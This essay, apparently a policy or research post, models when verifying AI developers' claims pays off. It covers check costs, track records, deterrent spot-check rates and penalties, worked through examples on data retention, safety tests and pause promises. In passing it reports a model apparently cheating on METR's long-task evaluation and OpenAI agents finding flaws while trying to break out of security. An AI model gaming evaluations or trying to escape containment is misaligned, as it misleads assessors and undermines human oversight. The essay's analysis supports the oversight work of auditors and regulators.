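Suppose q is 0.6, L is 1,000 and c is 10. If the claim is 95% likely to be true, a check saves 30 on average, three times its cost. If it is 99% likely to be true, a check saves only 6 and isn't worth making. But if L is 100,000, checking a 99% claim saves 600. Someone can therefore be equally confident in two claims from one developer and sensibly check only one of them.

The quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule in 1986 for manufacturers buying goods from suppliers (Baudin, 2017). The buyer inspects every item if the defect rate is above a threshold, and none otherwise. The threshold depends on the cost of inspecting an item and the cost of letting a defective one through. The rule above adds q because a check on an AI developer can easily miss the problem.

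Some claims are worth checking several times. Each check that finds no error makes the claim more believable, so the next check is worth less. In the example with L at 100,000, the first five checks are worth about 600, 241, 97, 39 and 16, and the sixth only 6. At 10 per check, only the first five are worth doing. This holds only if each check could catch errors that the earlier ones missed.

### When a record can replace a check

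A claim is no longer worth checking once the chance that it is false falls to c/(q × L). When L is 1,000, that threshold is 10/600, or one in 60. By the rule of three, n trials with no failures put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so justifying skipping the check takes about 180 comparable trials with no failures. When L is 100,000, the threshold is one in 6,000, which takes about 18,000 trials.

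A track record can replace verification for small, frequent and repairable matters, but not for rare and irreversible ones. A customer that checks a developer's daily bills against its own usage log will have about 180 trials after six months. If it has found no errors, it can reasonably stop checking every bill, because a later mistake would cost little and the developer could refund it. But at one model release a month, a developer would take 1,500 years to reach 18,000 releases.

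The figure of 180 is deliberately cautious. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then uses the average chance of failure instead of the upper bound, needs only 58 clean trials. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very high and very low rates, requires 29. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice. The cautious method also has a drawback. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. In the expensive case the choice hardly matters, since even the most lenient of the three methods requires about 3,000 trials.

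### Spot checks that deter

A company may become less careful if no one checks its claims, whereas machine parts don't become more defective when the buyer stops inspecting them. Keeping p high is therefore a second reason to check.

Suppose a breach of a promise would gain a developer g, and getting caught would cost it F. If somebody checks a fraction r of its claims, each breach has a chance r × q of exposure. The developer gains nothing on average from a breach if r × q × F is at least g, so the necessary rate is

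r ≥ g/(q × F).

With g at 6, q at 0.6 and F at 100, the rate is 10%. Checking one claim in ten costs an average of 1 per claim, compared with 10 per claim for checking them all. A developer that cheated anyway would, on average, have made about 17 breaches by the time it was first exposed, gaining 100 in total, and would then lose 100. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar condition, in which the company's other losses are added to the fine, F.

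A company with less to lose has to be checked at a higher rate. If F were 20, the checker would have to examine half the claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that when everyone is checked at the same rate, those who lose least when caught are the last to be deterred as that rate rises, and that deterring everyone is optimal only when checks are free. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore check a small developer with few customers more often than a famous one, even if both have clean records.

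The checker must also keep checking when checks seem wasteful. If the deterrent works, nearly every claim is true, so by the first rule one more check isn't worth doing. A checker who reasons this way will stop, and the developer can then start cheating. In theory, they settle where a check is only just worth doing, with one breach in 60 when L is 1,000. If the penalty were ten times higher, the checker would cut its rate from 10% to 1%, and breaches would stay at one in 60. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties".

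The checker can solve this problem by committing to a strategy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how announcing such a commitment can make an inspector the leader in the game. In the example, a law could require a regulator to check 11% of claims, chosen at random. The developer would know the rate but not which claims would be checked, and every breach would lose it money on average.

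A new developer could start with full checks and move to spot checks as it builds a good record. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a population of players who repeatedly cooperate with or cheat each other, where checking what a partner did lowers a player's payoff. One strategy was to check every round until the partner had built a good record, and only occasionally after that. This strategy did best in long relationships where the stakes were neither trivial nor very high.

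*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that occasional checking remained a successful strategy even when the model included an exploiter that cooperates until the checks relax and then cheats every round. In a long game, the exploiter would get away with cheating for about four rounds if its partner checked 25% of the time, and about 25 rounds if its partner checked 4% of the time. Cutting the checks from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the milder games but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player always does better in a single round by cheating.

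### When no penalty is large enough

Even checking every claim can deter only gains of up to q × F. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Amendments to the bill had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. With q at 0.6, a $1 million fine deters gains of up to $600,000, even if the state checks every time.

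One such fine would therefore not deter a developer that could save $20 million by skipping a test, though the developer might also fear losing customers. The European Union's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. If the company expected to pay the maximum, checking about 2% of the time would be enough to deter the same breach.

A big enough penalty deters deliberate breaches, but it doesn't stop honest mistakes or a reckless executive who thinks the checker won't notice. No fine could make up for a catastrophe, so if a false claim could lead to one, somebody has to check the claim every time, before the model is released.

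### Three claims

The table applies the first rule to a data-retention practice, a safety-test result and a promise to pause.

| Claim, and who relies on it | p | q | L | c | Average saving from a check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We delete your data after 30 days", to a shop | 90% | 0.6 | $1,000 | $500 | $60 | No |
| The same claim, to a bank | 99% | 0.6 | $50 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
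| "Our tests found no dangerous ability", to the public | 99% | 0.3 | $10 billion | $2 million | $30 million | Yes |
| "We would pause if a model were too dangerous", to the public | 50% | About 0 | $10 billion | $2 million | About 0 | No |
| "We have paused", to a rival | 80% | 0.8 | $500 million | $5 million | $80 million | Yes |

#### A data-retention practice

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts and the answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, to help it spot cyberattacks, and would not train on them. A shop that uses Fable to write product descriptions has little reason to check this, but a bank that gives it confidential merger plans has reason to, even if the bank is more confident in the claim, because it would lose more if the claim were false.

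The bank can't treat millions of untroubled conversations as evidence that Anthropic deletes data, because customers wouldn't notice if it failed to delete something. Waiting for an official check would take too long. According to Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings*, Canadian regulators began investigating OpenAI's handling of personal information after a complaint in 2023 and didn't report until May 2026. They found failures of consent and transparency, among others, but the models they had examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were old by then.

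A company can also break a promise to delete data without acting in bad faith. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) describes a May 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs users had asked it to delete. A check of OpenAI's procedures the month before could not have revealed that these logs would be kept.

The bank may do better to entrust less data to the developer. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November Anthropic began letting business customers store the 30 days of data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attacks and alerts both parties, but Anthropic can't read the data. The bank still has to trust that nobody keeps a copy of a prompt while the model is processing it. OpenAI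 is testing a method that would hide prompts from the company even during processing.

Deletion is harder to check once a model has learned from the data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a contest between an auditor and a company that is supposed to remove data from a trained model. It assumes the auditor already knows important facts about the model, for example through an official register, but an ordinary customer would not have this information.

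#### A safety-test result

A safety test can be worth checking even if the check misses most false claims. The check in the table misses 70% of them and still saves 15 times its cost. The developer would need about 4,500 comparable clean results before skipping the check was justified.

The value of q depends on the assessor's skill and on what it may publish. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. There is no sign that they suppressed anything, but readers should allow for the possibility. If an assessor catches 60% of false claims and the company would block publication of half of those findings, q is 0.6 for the company but only 0.3 for the public.

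METR tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's apparent cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In such a case, having a second assessor repeat the test with the same scoring rule adds little, and the money is better spent on finding out what the model did in those attempts.

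#### A promise to pause

A promise to pause offers almost nothing to check until the occasion to pause arises, so q is close to zero and checking isn't worth the money, however large L is. That is not a reason to believe the promise. The money is better spent checking whether anyone outside the company could enforce a pause.

Once a developer says it has paused, its records of computing power become useful evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, resumed on 1 October and disclosed the resumption on 23 October. OpenAI said it had tightened security, blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found while trying to break out. A rival that had slowed down because of OpenAI's pause could have relied on outdated information for three weeks.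 An assessor with continuous access could have told the rival about the resumption on the first day, if the terms allowed it.

Spot checks alone are unlikely to keep a developer to such a promise. If breaking it were worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine would be far too small to deter it, so the public would need someone with the power to stop the training.

### What the rule leaves out

A check can wrongly reject a true claim. Suppose this happens to 5% of true claims and costs 500 each time, perhaps because a useful model comes out late. In the first example, with p at 95%, false alarms would cost about 24 on average. The check would then save only 6, less than its price of 10. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections with false alarms, but *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still lists noisy or partial verification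 among the problems its audit policies don't cover.

Giving an assessor access can also cause leaks. If access carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret worth 20,000, the expected loss of 20 raises the cost of the check from 10 to 30, which cancels out everything it would have saved. An assessor who works on the developer's premises and uses its devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, may cost more to employ but reduces this risk.

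Nobody knows L for a catastrophe, but it is often enough to know whether L exceeds the break-even loss, c/((1 − p) × q). For the safety test in the table, that is about $670 million, and an engineered epidemic would surely cost more. The harder problem is that people count different losses. A developer deciding how much testing to buy may count only its own losses, and so check less than the public would want.

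Finally, a company may learn what the checker looks at. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those it inspects. A given deficiency has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three, if the auditor chooses the controls unpredictably each year. If the auditor inspects the same eight every year, the company can neglect the other twelve without risk of discovery.

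Employees can make this kind of evasion harder, because a company may know which controls an auditor will inspect but can't be sure which employee will talk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.
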